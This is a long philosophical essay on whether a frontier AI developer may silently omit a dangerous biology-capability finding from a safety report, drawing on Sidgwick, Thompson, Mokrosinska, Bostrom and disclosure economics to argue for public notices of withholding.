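Henry Sidgwick denied that a right rule must be fit for everyone to know. As a utilitarian, he held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he concluded that some acts are right only if they stay secret. Other people may copy or misunderstand an act they know about, so an act that would be beneficial in secret can do more harm than good once it is known.

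Sidgwick compares lying with celibacy, since either would be disastrous if everyone practised it. We can safely tell everyone that they may stay celibate, because most people will want to marry anyway. But telling everyone that they may lie is not safe, because the feeling against lying would fade once people generally thought it legitimate. So if a particular lie does more good than harm, the person who tells it should not advertise that it was right.

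Sidgwick then extends the argument from acts to teaching, saying it may be right to teach one group openly what it would be wrong to teach others. He adds that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right would do harm if it spread, so the few who hold it should keep it fairly secret. If they can't, it may be better for ordinary moral opinion to reject it. In a passage reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* (2006), he concedes that utilitarians have strong reasons to maintain the common view that secrecy doesn't make a bad act good. Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism", because the enlightened few hide even the fact that they have suppressed their doctrine.

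Sidgwick was thinking of the public as it actually is, whose members may lack the time to work out hard cases, read exceptions too broadly, and distrust a rule that has many of them. He thought that in a community made up only of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie while holding that others in the same position should not tell it. The philosopher Adrian Piper argued in 1978 that even such a community might need secrecy. If people knew that everyone would break a promise whenever the calculation favoured it, they could no longer plan around one another's promises.

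Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). Consequentialism is the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. They argue that consequentialism seems to imply that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. As a mild example, a teacher who quietly gives a struggling pupil an extra day for an essay may do some good, but telling the class would undo it, because everyone would then want an extra day.

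They also argue that accepting esoteric morality, the view that a right rule may have to be kept secret from most people, helps explain why we should accept consequentialism even though we disapprove of some of its implications. One possible explanation is that a society does well to teach its members to disapprove of secret exceptions to its rules, because most people who make them will make them badly. People will then also disapprove of the rare justified exception, so their disapproval is weak evidence that it was wrong.

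### The objections to a secret morality

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of the governor in a British colony. The label compares Sidgwick's enlightened few with colonial officials who manage a population by principles it does not share. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013), in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish version of their article, describe the same division between enlightened utilitarians, who can live by refined and complicated rules, and everyone else. The objection would still apply if the officials got every decision right, because the people they govern would have no chance to judge the reasons for how they are treated.

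Brad Hooker, whose theory de Lazari-Radek and Singer had attacked, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). Hooker is a rule-consequentialist, so he judges moral rules by their results and judges acts by the rules. He thinks that moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know, teach as part of moral education, and use to justify their behaviour to others. People who follow a secret rule can't justify their behaviour with it, because they can't cite it to others.

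Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a moral theory esoteric if, supposing it is true, the theory itself gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it in their decisions. What these people morally ought to believe then differs from what they ought to believe on the evidence. Cholbi's own objection is that people have special first-hand knowledge of what a burden means in their own lives, so a theory can't justify the burdens it gives them unless it is open to their scrutiny.

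Sidgwick's defenders can answer that these critics assume what they need to prove. If only results matter, justifying ourselves to other people matters only when it improves the results. They can make the same objection to Rawls, who admits that his condition rests on a stipulation. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept, because they disagree about what a morality is for. But a developer can assess its own case without settling that dispute, because Sidgwick's argument also depends on facts.

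### A developer that thinks the public is better off not knowing

Suppose the managers who know about the biology finding believe the public is better off not knowing that anything is missing from the report. They expect a notice would frighten people who could do nothing about it and lead newspapers to speculate about something worse, so they leave the finding out without saying so. If they follow Sidgwick consistently, they must hide their rule as well, because readers who learned that the developer sometimes omits findings for the readers' own good would worry about every report. The best way to hide it would be to promise publicly to mark every redaction, and to break that promise whenever they thought breaking it would do more good.

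This rule fails Andrew Williams's standard completely, since it works only while the public doesn't know about it. The managers could fairly reply that Rawls was writing about the basic structure of a society, not about companies. But they would still face the critics' objection about justification. If someone who fell ill in an outbreak asked why she had never been told that information was being withheld, the managers would have no honest answer that they were willing to give.

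Open withholding already keeps the content secret. On Sidgwick's own terms, the managers can therefore count as a benefit of silence only what they gain by also hiding the fact that they are withholding something, such as less alarm. Call this gain B. Let C be the loss if the omission comes to light, including the loss of readers' trust in the developer's other reports, and let p be the probability that the secret holds. Silence then has a better expected result than open withholding only if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that p must be greater than C ÷ (B + C).

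If exposure would do five times as much harm as successful silence does good, silence has a positive expected value only when the secret has a better than 83% chance of surviving. A secret with a 95% chance of surviving each year has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten years.

The Sidgwickian argument depends on the empirical premise that the secret will hold and the managers' judgement is unbiased. Sidgwick limits his claim to acts that someone can do with "comparative secrecy", or to cases where it is reasonable to expect perfect secrecy.

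A frontier developer can't safely assume that a secret like this will hold. Employees who read the unredacted report could notice an unmarked gap, an outside laboratory could find the ability in its own tests, and a member of Congress could ask about it directly. Users may also discover the ability once the model is on sale. We don't hear about the secrets that last, so nobody can estimate with much precision how likely one is to hold.

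The managers are also badly placed to judge without bias, because silence benefits them. A notice might delay the release or attract regulators, and they could easily mistake trouble for the company for harm to the public. Suppose B is really 1 and C is 5, but the managers put B at 3. They will think silence is worthwhile if the secret has a better than 62.5% chance of holding, when the correct threshold is 83%. Outsiders can't correct the mistake, because they don't know that the managers made an estimate.

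Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues more generally that even if most people are foolish, their leaders are not necessarily wiser. That depends on how the leaders got their positions. Leaders chosen at random, or by a process that works against wise candidates, have no reason to trust their own judgement over everyone else's. Companies presumably choose managers mostly for their ability to build and sell products, which does not guarantee good judgement about what strangers should know.

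Even defending esoteric morality in public can make people trust a writer somewhat less. The economist Bryan Caplan accuses Singer of telling a "noble lie" about charity by asking people to give less than his utilitarianism requires, so as not to put them off giving. Caplan cites the 2010 article as support and claims in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* that a podcast interview with Singer confirmed this explanation. Whether or not Caplan is right, readers who know that a writer defends secret moral rules have some reason to wonder which of his public statements he means. Readers who learned that a developer had acted on such a rule would have the same doubt about its safety reports.

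If the secret is unlikely to hold, by Sidgwick's own reasoning the managers should probably announce that they are withholding something. If their judgement is likely to be biased, they have a utilitarian reason to announce every omission instead of deciding case by case, much as Sidgwick thought that most people should treat lying as simply wrong. They would sometimes announce an omission when silence would have been slightly better, but they would avoid the worse mistakes of trusting a biased estimate. A committed Sidgwickian could still insist that there might be a rare case in which the secret would hold and the managers' judgement was sound. But managers can't safely conclude that they are in such a case just because they feel sure of it, since biased managers would feel just as sure.

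## Thompson's second-order publicity and whether a company owes it

Kant's test and Rawls's condition both apply to rules, so a developer could come close to meeting them by publishing its rule for withholding information and a yearly count of its omissions, without announcing any particular omission. In *Democratic Secrecy*, Thompson (1999) sets a stricter condition, that a government may keep something secret only if it is open about the decision to do so.

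Citizens need to know what officials are doing, and why, to hold them to account. Yet *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) quotes Thompson as saying that with some policies "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process". Chinen gives the example of Americans breaking Japan's diplomatic codes before the attack on Pearl Harbor. If the US government had published what it learned this way, Japan could have changed its codes and cut off the information.

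Voters could reasonably want such a policy while knowing that it can't work if they watch it being carried out. In a sentence reprinted in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), Thompson says that democratic values, which count against secrecy, also supply some of the strongest arguments for it.

Thompson's solution is to keep the content secret and make the decision public, which he calls "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, takes this to mean that officials admit they are keeping something secret, give their reasons in terms of general policies, and tell the public how they adopt secret policies. In her example, citizens know the government's policy against terrorism and the law on classifying intelligence about it. They don't know the intelligence, but they can object to the policy or the law and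 ask officials to defend both.

Thompson and the political theorist Amy Gutmann had already set out a similar standard in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), which argues that citizens and officials should justify laws to one another with reasons. They allow a government to keep the details of a policy secret, but not the policy itself or the fact that the details are secret. Citizens must also be able to decide whether the policy is justified before the government carries it out, and to review the details afterward. The aim is to let citizens challenge those who keep the secret and "ultimately to decide whether the secret should be kept".

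Unmarked police cars, for example, meet this standard. Everyone can know that the police use them to catch speeding drivers without knowing which cars they are or where they will be. Voters who think the practice is underhand can try to end it, and a newspaper can later check whether the police used the cars mainly in poor neighbourhoods.

### Limits by degree and by time

Thompson's approach limits both how much officials hide and how long they hide it. Each limit makes up for a weakness in the other. A general description of a policy lets people object before it does any damage, but may leave out what they would object to most. Later disclosure supplies the details, but too late to change what happened.

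A developer with the biology finding could limit the degree of secrecy by publishing that its model gives real help in biology while withholding the task and the method. Limiting its duration is harder, because instructions for a dangerous biological task may be just as dangerous in twenty years, whereas a troop movement stops being sensitive once the troops have arrived. The developer can still set a date for reconsidering the decision, as some governments do with classified documents. According to *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Poland must review its classified documents every five years.

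Thompson asks for actual publicity, not just a policy that could survive it. He does say that citizens might well consent to some secret policies "if they had the opportunity", which sounds like Kant's hypothetical test. But if hypothetical consent were enough, officials could say nothing whenever they judged that citizens would agree. Holding officials to account involves asking questions, voting and suing, and citizens can't do those things if officials only imagine their response. Officials can also be wrong about what people would accept, and they are more likely to find out if they ask.

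Gutmann and Thompson add an argument from respect. Chinen explains that, in their view, people who impose their will on others owe them reasons they can understand. Their hard case is the 2003 Iraq war. The Bush administration argued, partly from classified information, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and was associated with terrorists who had attacked the United States. Neither claim proved true. Gutmann and Thompson write that when a government's main reason for war turns out to be false or deceptive, its respect for citizens is called into question as well as its case for war.

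The Iraq case is also awkward for Thompson. The administration did not hide that it had secret evidence. It gave general reasons and spent months debating with Congress and the United Nations. So it met much of his standard, yet the public still could not tell that the reasons were bad.

### Reasons that nobody outside can check

Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, makes this the centre of his criticism. His example is Alberto Gonzales, then the US attorney general, who defended a warrantless surveillance programme as "extremely helpful" in protecting the country, but said he couldn't give examples because the programme was highly classified. Sagar calls this an appeal to suppressed evidence. Citizens can't check such a claim, but they can't sensibly reject every one either, since they allowed the government to keep secrets because some information has to stay secret.

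Sagar also asks who decides how harmful disclosure would be. The public can't weigh the harm without seeing the information, so the decision falls to the executive, the branch the public is trying to check. He compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". The same problem arises with reasons, because giving a reason for a secret can also do damage. Under Gutmann and Thompson's standard, a government that wanted secret prisons would need public approval for the general policy, though not for any particular prison. But it could reply that even discussing the policy would be dangerous, and the public couldn't tell whether that was true.

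If citizens insist on reasons anyway, Sagar expects them to get very general ones. For half a century, the US government mostly refused to reveal even the total budget of its intelligence agencies, saying that this would endanger their "sources and methods". William Colby, a former director of the CIA, told Congress that publishing a single figure would start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and that this debate would soon lead to a description of the agencies' activities.

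Colby's warning was partly a complaint that citizens would ask questions, but second-order publicity is meant to let them do that. In 2007 Congress required the government to publish its total intelligence spending each year, and the agencies have continued to work in secret. This suggests that officials overestimated the harm of publishing the figure, though it doesn't prove that publishing it would always have been harmless.

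Sagar is right that second-order publicity doesn't let citizens verify a reason, but it does let them ask whether the reason fits the kind of thing being withheld, whether the same officials have misused it before, and whether it covers everything they are withholding. Chinen suggests that people ask proponents of secrecy tough questions and heavily discount their argument if the answers are unsatisfactory. Unlike the blanket scepticism that Sagar rejects, this approach still allows officials to earn belief by giving good answers.

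Sometimes stating the reason for secrecy would reveal the secret. For such cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a government could publish a rule allowing officials to withhold even their reason if giving it would defeat a legitimate purpose. The entry adds that the list of legitimate purposes must be open to public discussion and that there must be procedural checks. Without those checks, Sagar's objection would apply again, because officials would decide for themselves when the rule applied.

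So second-order publicity is not enough to prevent abuse. Somebody outside the executive also has to see the evidence, and it is a separate problem how outside reviewers might do this for a developer. An announcement is still useful where no reviewer exists yet, because people are unlikely to demand a review of something they have never heard of.

### Whether the state needs permission for each secret

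Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, rejects Thompson's assumption that a secret policy lacks democratic authority until second-order publicity makes up for what citizens don't know. She argues that citizens' ignorance of the policy's content never affected its authority, so second-order publicity has nothing to make up for.

Mokrosinska's argument relies on the idea that political authority is "content-independent". A tax law binds people, even those who think it foolish or have never read it, because a legislature with the right to make it did so by the proper procedure. On this view, citizens authorise the state's power to make decisions within certain limits, and they don't need to know about each decision. If they can authorise policies they happen not to know about, they can also authorise policies that the state hides from them. She therefore calls second-order publicity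 "redundant" as a source of authority.

Mokrosinska's defence does not free governments from announcing that they have secrets, because she applies it only to shallow secrets, whose existence is known. When a state marks a document "classified", it is telling citizens not to look for the contents, and people can't follow an instruction they were never given. A state that hides even the existence of a secret therefore has no authority for the restriction. Citizens also can't demand an account of a programme they don't know exists.

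Mokrosinska and Thompson therefore agree, for different reasons, that the public must know that the state is keeping a secret, but they disagree about the purpose of the announcement. Thompson thinks the stated reasons help give the policy its authority. Mokrosinska thinks they matter only because they help citizens hold officials to account, and that they do so only partly.

The Manhattan Project is the standard counterexample. The public knew nothing about it, and many of the people working on it did not know they were making atomic bombs. Gabriel Schoenfeld defends its secrecy by arguing that a democracy has to survive before it can do anything else. Mokrosinska replies that a good purpose may justify an undemocratic act without making it democratic, much as breaking into a car to drive an accident victim to hospital is still breaking into a car.

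In an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), she also argues that necessity can't give a government authority to keep secrets. At most, its citizens may look back and find that, all things considered, they have no reason to regret what it did. She calls this "vindication", a term she borrows from the philosopher David Owen, and officials can't claim it in advance.

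### Approval given in advance

Another worry about Thompson's account is that general approval doesn't show much. Citizens could approve of secret prisons for terrorists without imagining how guards in a particular prison would treat the inmates. Thompson conceded in a 1987 book that a judgement about a general policy often misses what is controversial about a particular application.

General rules also tend to become more permissive. Mokrosinska considers a rule that lets officials override a principle once a threat is serious enough. When an unforeseen kind of threat appears, officials lower the threshold to deal with it. They can do the same for each new threat until the principle no longer restrains them.

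She illustrates the danger with the British government's refusal to release minutes of the Cabinet meetings on military action in Iraq. Ministers used a veto meant for exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner, who oversees the freedom of information law, warned that if ministers kept vetoing most orders to release Cabinet minutes, the most important meetings would always count as exceptional.

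The best remedy is to announce each use of a rule as well as the rule itself. A single notice reveals little, but a series of notices shows how often officials rely on a ground for secrecy and for what sorts of information. If a ministry cites national security to withhold its troop movements and later to withhold the cost of its offices, people can object to the second use and ask for a narrower rule. When officials later release the details, people can also judge whether they were right to approve the policy. Mokrosinska points out that judging afterwards gives little opportunity to put things right. But it can improve the next decision, and officials who expect it have more reason to be careful.

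Second-order publicity would require a developer to announce each omission. Publishing its rule for omissions once may satisfy Kant's test, but readers' approval would then be thin in the way Thompson worried about.

### Does the duty reach a private company?

All of these arguments are about the state. Thompson's case relies on the consent of the governed and on the idea that officials act on behalf of citizens. A frontier developer doesn't govern anyone, and it mostly acts on behalf of its owners.

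A developer might go further and claim a right to privacy. The legal scholar Alan Westin argued that privacy protects the ability of groups, including corporations, to make their own decisions without outside pressure. Mokrosinska accepts this for many groups but denies that a government has privacy against its own citizens, because it is accountable to them.

The distinction between privacy and secrecy is relevant here because private matters are nobody else's business. A person who keeps a diary has no duty to tell the neighbours that it exists. If the biology finding were private in this sense, the developer would not have to announce that it was withholding the finding.

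Mokrosinska, following the philosopher Sissela Bok, distinguishes private information, which concerns the person or group claiming privacy, from confidential information, which typically affects other people too. A test showing that a model could help someone start an outbreak isn't private in this sense, because it concerns everyone who might catch the disease. The developer may still have good reasons to keep the result secret, but it can't justify the secrecy by claiming privacy.

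Three further arguments support extending Thompson's duty to companies.

Gutmann and Thompson say that people who impose their will on others owe them reasons. A developer that releases a dangerous model imposes a risk, which is not quite the same, but in both cases somebody else decides what may happen to you. The difficulty is that nearly everyone imposes risks, and drivers do it every day without explaining themselves to pedestrians. But legislators made the rules of the road in public, and pedestrians can see how people drive. Developers still decide largely for themselves how much biological risk is acceptable in a new model, so the people affected can't look to an earlier public decision for reasons.

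People have a weaker claim to be told something if they can easily find it out, but they can't easily find out about a model's risks because the developer controls the evidence. Outside testers such as SecureBio need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release or with its filters switched off. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test the public version, but its filters may hide a dangerous ability.

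*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* contains a related argument about human rights. Some philosophers think people have a right to the information they need to function adequately in their circumstances. That right can apply to governments because modern governments shape those circumstances. Stone Age cave dwellers had no such governments, but they could still have had a right to information relevant to their circumstances. If so, the right does not depend on governments, and it is hard to see why it should never apply to a company whose products also shape people's circumstances. That extension is contestable, because the same essay leaves legislatures to settle what the right covers.

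Legislators rely on developers' reports when they decide how to regulate AI. Suppose a developer tells a committee that its test results show no need for stricter rules, and leaves out the biology finding without saying so. This is worse than what Gonzales did, because he at least admitted that he was relying on evidence he couldn't share, whereas the committee wouldn't know that its information was incomplete. Chinen observes that secrecy lets a government pass the harm from inaccurate information on to citizens without answering for it, and a company can do the same. This argument applies only to companies that try to influence public decisions or whose reports legislators use, but that clearly includes frontier developers.

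### Ownership, competition and the missing mandate

Some writers argue that citizens own government information because civil servants gather it with public money. This argument for open government does not apply to companies, because investors pay for a developer's tests.

But ownership of a report doesn't settle who needs to know about it. Suppose a family owns a dam above a village and hires an engineer, who finds a serious crack. The report belongs to the family, and they might have a reason not to publish the drawings, such as fear of sabotage. No matter who paid the engineer, the villagers have a claim to know that the family is withholding something about the dam's safety, because they live below the dam.

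Bok discusses trade and corporate secrecy in a chapter of *Secrets* (1982). The usual defences of such secrecy include property and the incentive to innovate, since a company has less reason to invent something if its rivals can immediately copy it. These are good reasons to keep a formula from a competitor but much weaker reasons to hide the existence of a hazard report, since a competitor can't copy a product from a notice that some safety results are missing.

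One of Bok's reasons for state secrecy fits companies better. Chinen reports that she thinks government agencies, like other groups, need to deliberate in private, because premature publicity can stifle discussion. A developer's testers also need time to repeat a surprising result and argue about what it means, so requiring a public notice on the day the first alarming result appears would be unreasonable. The duty should begin once the developer relies on its tests in public, by publishing a report or releasing the model. Otherwise the developer could stay silent indefinitely by saying it was still discussing the results.

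Competition is a more practical problem. A developer that announces an omission invites questions that a silent rival avoids, and it might lose customers to that rival. If the rival's models were more dangerous, the announcement could even make the public less safe. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all act on it, nobody announces anything. A rule binding all of them would greatly reduce the problem, which is an argument for making one. Until then, a developer may be justified by this disadvantage in saying very little about omissions that protect its training methods. The disadvantage is a poor reason for silence about a danger to strangers, who would bear a risk so that the developer could avoid awkward questions.

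The most serious objection is that companies have no electoral mandate. Governments owe voters an account of what they do because voters choose them and can remove them, but the public did not choose a developer's managers and can't dismiss them. A defender of the company could add that it is already properly accountable through the law. On this view, the legislature decides what companies must disclose, and a company that obeys has nothing further to explain.

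This objection defeats part of Thompson's argument. A developer doesn't need the consent of the governed to do business, so it can't owe second-order publicity as a way of obtaining that consent. It also has no duty to put its disclosure policy to a public vote.

But leaving the matter to the legislature works only if legislators know roughly what companies are withholding. If developers silently omit findings about dangerous abilities, legislators may not realise that there is anything to regulate. A company therefore can't fully justify its silence by saying that it obeys existing law if that silence helps to keep the law as it is.

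The lack of a mandate also weakens the company's position. On Mokrosinska's account, officials may decide what to keep from the public because citizens have given them that power, which nobody has given to a developer's managers. The managers may keep secrets because people and companies are generally free to keep their affairs private, and that freedom is weakest when the secret is about a danger to somebody else.

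Business ethics has its own publicity tests. Laura Nash's *Ethics Without the Sermon* (1981) lists twelve questions for managers, including whether they could disclose a decision without qualms to their boss, their family and society as a whole. In a popular version, managers ask themselves how they would feel if the decision appeared on the front page of a newspaper.

These tests treat managers as answerable to outsiders, but they share a weakness with Kant's because the manager runs them alone. They also depend on the manager's feelings. A shameless manager passes easily, while a conscientious one would rightly have qualms about putting the biology finding on a front page. The test works better if managers apply it to the decision to withhold the finding instead of to the finding itself. They should then be able to tell the public that they are withholding something and why, and Thompson's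 standard requires them to do so.

### What survives, and what the developer must say

An AI company has a narrower duty than the one Thompson gives governments. It should announce that it is withholding information about a serious risk to people outside the company if those people can't reasonably find the information themselves. It doesn't have to announce that it is withholding ordinary trade secrets, personnel matters or unfinished analyses. It also doesn't need the public's approval before it adopts a rule for withholding, though it should publish the rule.

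The developer owes this notice to the people who bear the risk. An outbreak could reach almost anyone, so the notice must be public. Telling only customers, or telling a regulator in confidence, would leave out most of the people in danger. Legislators and regulators have an additional claim because they make decisions on other people's behalf, and it may be safe to tell them more than the public is told.

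An announcement should contain:

1. **The omission.** The developer says that it has left something out and, if possible, where.
2. **The subject.** It names the kind of risk, such as biological misuse, so that people can tell whether the omission concerns them.
3. **The reason.** It gives the ground for this particular omission and the published rule that allows it.
4. **The process.** It says who made the decision and whether anyone outside the company has seen the full result.
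5. **The effect on its conclusions.** It says whether its published assessment of the model's risk takes the missing result into account.
6. **A review date.** It says when it will reconsider.

The first four items follow from Thompson's demand for openness about the fact, reasons and process of secrecy, and the last follows from his time limit on secrecy. The fifth partly answers Sagar. Readers can't check evidence they haven't seen, but they need to know whether a reassuring conclusion was written with that evidence in mind.

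A short notice would be enough for the biology finding: "We have left out the results of one test of biological misuse because the details could help someone cause harm. Our safety committee approved this under section 4 of our disclosure policy, and an outside laboratory has read the full results. We took them into account in our overall risk rating. We will review this decision in six months." The "Appendix redacted" entry in Anthropic's February risk report falls short because it does not name the subject.

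Sometimes even a notice like this would help an attacker. The developer may then make it vaguer, but only as far as preventing the harm requires, and it should restore the missing details once that is safe. A developer that concludes it can't safely say anything is in roughly the position of the officials who ran the Manhattan Project. Its decision may turn out to have been right, but it will eventually have to disclose the secret for anyone to confirm that.

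## What an announcement of withholding gives away

A developer that announces it has left out the results of a biological test reveals that it ran the test, that it thought the results worth hiding, and that they might help someone cause harm. People planning an outbreak can read the announcement, and so can customers, journalists and investors, who may assume that the missing results are terrible. This is the main practical objection to open withholding, and its force depends on how much each audience can infer.

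### What attackers learn

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Among the forms it distinguishes, a data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, because a capable person may need to know only that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. An attacker has many possible ways to do harm and must search for one that will work, so pointing to a promising one shortens the search.

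The notice "we have left out the results of one test of biological misuse" contains no dangerous data. It could still be an idea hazard if attackers can infer that the model gives real help, and an attention hazard because it directs them to this model and to biology. The general area is already public, since OpenAI has openly rated its models High in biology, but attackers might learn that this particular model is worth trying.

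How much an attacker learns from a notice of withholding depends on when the developer issues one. Suppose the attacker thinks one new model in ten gives real help with a dangerous task. If the developer withholds biology results for every model that gives such help and for no others, anyone who knows this can be certain of the finding as soon as the notice appears. If it also withholds them for a third of the models that give no help, perhaps because the test questions are sensitive, the attacker's estimate rises only to one in four. If it withholds them for every model, the estimate stays at one in ten.

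A notice can also give away who holds the secret. Bostrom describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having some information makes a person a target. If a developer names the outside laboratory that read the full results, thieves learn where to find another copy, which may be less well guarded. The developer could instead call the reviewer "an independent biosecurity laboratory", but readers would then find it harder to judge its independence.

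Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who discovers them may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Psychologists have found a similar effect, in which people presume that classified information is of higher quality than common knowledge (Baum and Critcher, 2020, *The costs of not disclosing*).

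Announcing that a finding is being withheld reveals that it exists, but an adversary can also discover a silent omission. If an employee leaked that a developer had hidden even the existence of a biology finding, the finding would look more valuable than if the developer had mentioned the withholding in a routine report. So the developer has to weigh a small, certain leak against a larger one that may never happen.

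### Why an audience may take silence as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a seller who knows the quality of a product may be unable to gain by keeping quiet about it. Sah and Read illustrate this in *Mind The (Information) Gap* with a student who reports grades of A, A and B but leaves out a fourth. If the missing grade were an A, she would have reported it, so an employer can rule that out. B is now the best grade she could be hiding, and a student with a B would rather report it than let the employer suspect something worse. The same reasoning rules out C and then D, so the employer concludes that she got an F. Economists call this unraveling, because each disclosure makes the remaining silence look worse and pushes someone else to disclose.

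If unraveling worked perfectly for AI developers, a duty to announce omissions would be unnecessary. Readers would assume that any omitted finding was the worst possible one, so any developer with a milder finding would publish it.

Sah and Read list the conditions this result needs. The person with the information must be unable to misrepresent it credibly and able to disclose it at no cost. Everyone must agree on which results are good and which are bad, and must know the range of possible results. All of this must be common knowledge.

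The biology finding does not meet these conditions. Publishing it could help someone start an outbreak. Outsiders can't easily test the model without its filters, so they may believe a developer's denial for a long time. Most readers also couldn't tell whether a given laboratory test score was alarming, so they would be wrong to assume the worst about every gap, and a developer with something to hide can benefit from their uncertainty.

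The accounting scholar Ronald Dye found another reason why unraveling can stop. His *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers a manager who may or may not have private information about a company's value. Investors who hear nothing can't assume the worst, because the manager may have no news. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one who knows nothing, while managers with good news speak up.

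Dye's result fits silent withholding closely. If a report doesn't mention a biological test, the developer may have hidden the result or may never have run the test. Open withholding removes that doubt but creates a similar one about whether the developer has a genuine reason for withholding the result.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are the author's own arithmetic, based on Dye's reasoning. Suppose a developer's findings range in severity from 0 (harmless) to 100 (catastrophic), with every value equally likely. The developer wants the public's estimate of the severity to be as low as possible. It can publish a finding truthfully or announce that it has a good reason to withhold it. With probability q, a genuine reason unrelated to the finding's severity bars disclosure. The public knows q but can't check the reason in any particular case.

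A developer with a genuine reason to withhold a finding always does so. A developer without one publishes a mild finding, because the truth makes a better impression than a notice of withholding would, but withholds a severe finding and falsely claims to have a reason. At some threshold severity, t, publishing and withholding look equally bad. A sensible reader who sees a notice assumes the average severity of all withheld findings, so t must equal that average.

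Writing x for t ÷ 100, this gives:

x = [q/2 + (1 − q)(1 − x²)/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)(1 − x)]

The denominator is the share of findings that developers withhold, whether for genuine or false reasons. The numerator is that share multiplied by the average severity of the withheld findings. The equation simplifies to qx² = (1 − x)², so t = 100 ÷ (1 + √q).

If q is 0.5, t is 58.6. Out of 1,000 findings, developers would withhold 500 for genuine reasons, with an average severity of 50. Of the other 500, about 207 are more severe than 58.6, and developers would withhold these while giving false reasons. Their average severity is 79.3. The average severity of all 707 withheld findings is then 58.6, which equals t, as required.

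| Chance of a genuine reason (q) | Threshold for hiding, and public's estimate after a notice (t) | Share of findings withheld | Share of notices with a false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9 | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 76.0 | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | 58.6 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 51.3 | 95% | 5% |

The rarer genuine reasons are, the more suspicious readers should be. If q is 0.1, about two-thirds of the notices are dishonest, and readers who see a notice will estimate a severity of 76.0, even if it comes from an honest developer withholding a finding with a severity of only 20. As q approaches zero, the threshold approaches 100 and unraveling becomes complete.

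The same formula describes silent withholding if q is the chance that the developer has nothing to report, for example because it never ran the test. When it has nothing to report, the danger is unknown but still averages 50. If readers think there is a 90% chance that the developer never ran the test, it can silently hide any finding worse than 51.3, and careful readers will estimate the danger at only 51.3. They would be more suspicious if they expected every frontier developer to run the test. So silence protects a developer best when the secret is deepest, meaning that nobody outside thought to ask about the danger.

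If an independent body could check every reason, developers with false reasons would have to publish, and only honest ones would issue notices. Readers could infer nothing about severity from a notice, so they would estimate 50, the average of all findings. An honest developer therefore gains from verification. If q is 0.1, the public's estimate after a notice falls from 76.0 to 50.

The example assumes that the reason for withholding is unrelated to severity. This may be roughly true of trade secrets, but it is unlikely to be true of misuse, because the findings that would help an attacker most tend to be severe. Suppose instead that the chance of a genuine reason rises with severity, from 20% for a finding of severity 20 to 90% for a finding of severity 90. Half of all findings still have a genuine reason, but even if somebody confirms every reason, a notice now implies an average severity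 of 66.7, barely less than the 67.8 it implies without any checking.

Verification does much less for a developer that cites misuse than for one that cites trade secrets, because most of the bad impression is accurate. Findings that are dangerous to publish are worse on average. The developer can't complain that the public has misunderstood its notice, and the people at risk lose nothing by having a more accurate estimate of the risk. But attackers can make the same estimate, and a severe finding is an opportunity for them.

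### How people react to missing information

Real readers are often less careful than the imaginary ones in the example. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to share private information and a receiver had to act on what the sender disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done.

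The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who expected less suspicion withheld more. This suggests that companies can learn that silence works. The dependence on feedback is also a problem for readers of safety reports. Unlike diners, who find out whether they misjudged a restaurant when they eat there, these readers may never learn what a reassuring report left out without saying so.

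Outside the laboratory, companies also seem to rely on customers not assuming the worst when information is withheld. Sah and Read describe a study of salad dressings in which nearly all low-fat brands disclosed their fat content, compared with 60% of those with intermediate fat content and 20% of the fattiest. Film studios often don't show films to reviewers before release if they expect poor reviews, and these films initially draw larger audiences than they would have with poor reviews. Restaurants that had to display their hygiene ratings improved more than those that could choose whether to. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, argues that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

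In their first experiment, Sah and Read asked 493 people to imagine choosing a doctor online. Participants saw four of a doctor's five patient ratings, each out of 100, along with the averages for all doctors in the city, which ranged from 78 to 85, and estimated the missing rating. The average estimate was 77.0 when the researchers said they had removed the rating at random, and 75.9 when they said the doctor "did not provide" it, which was not a significant difference. The estimate fell to 70.4 when they said the doctor "refused to provide" the rating, although the doctor had withheld it in both cases.

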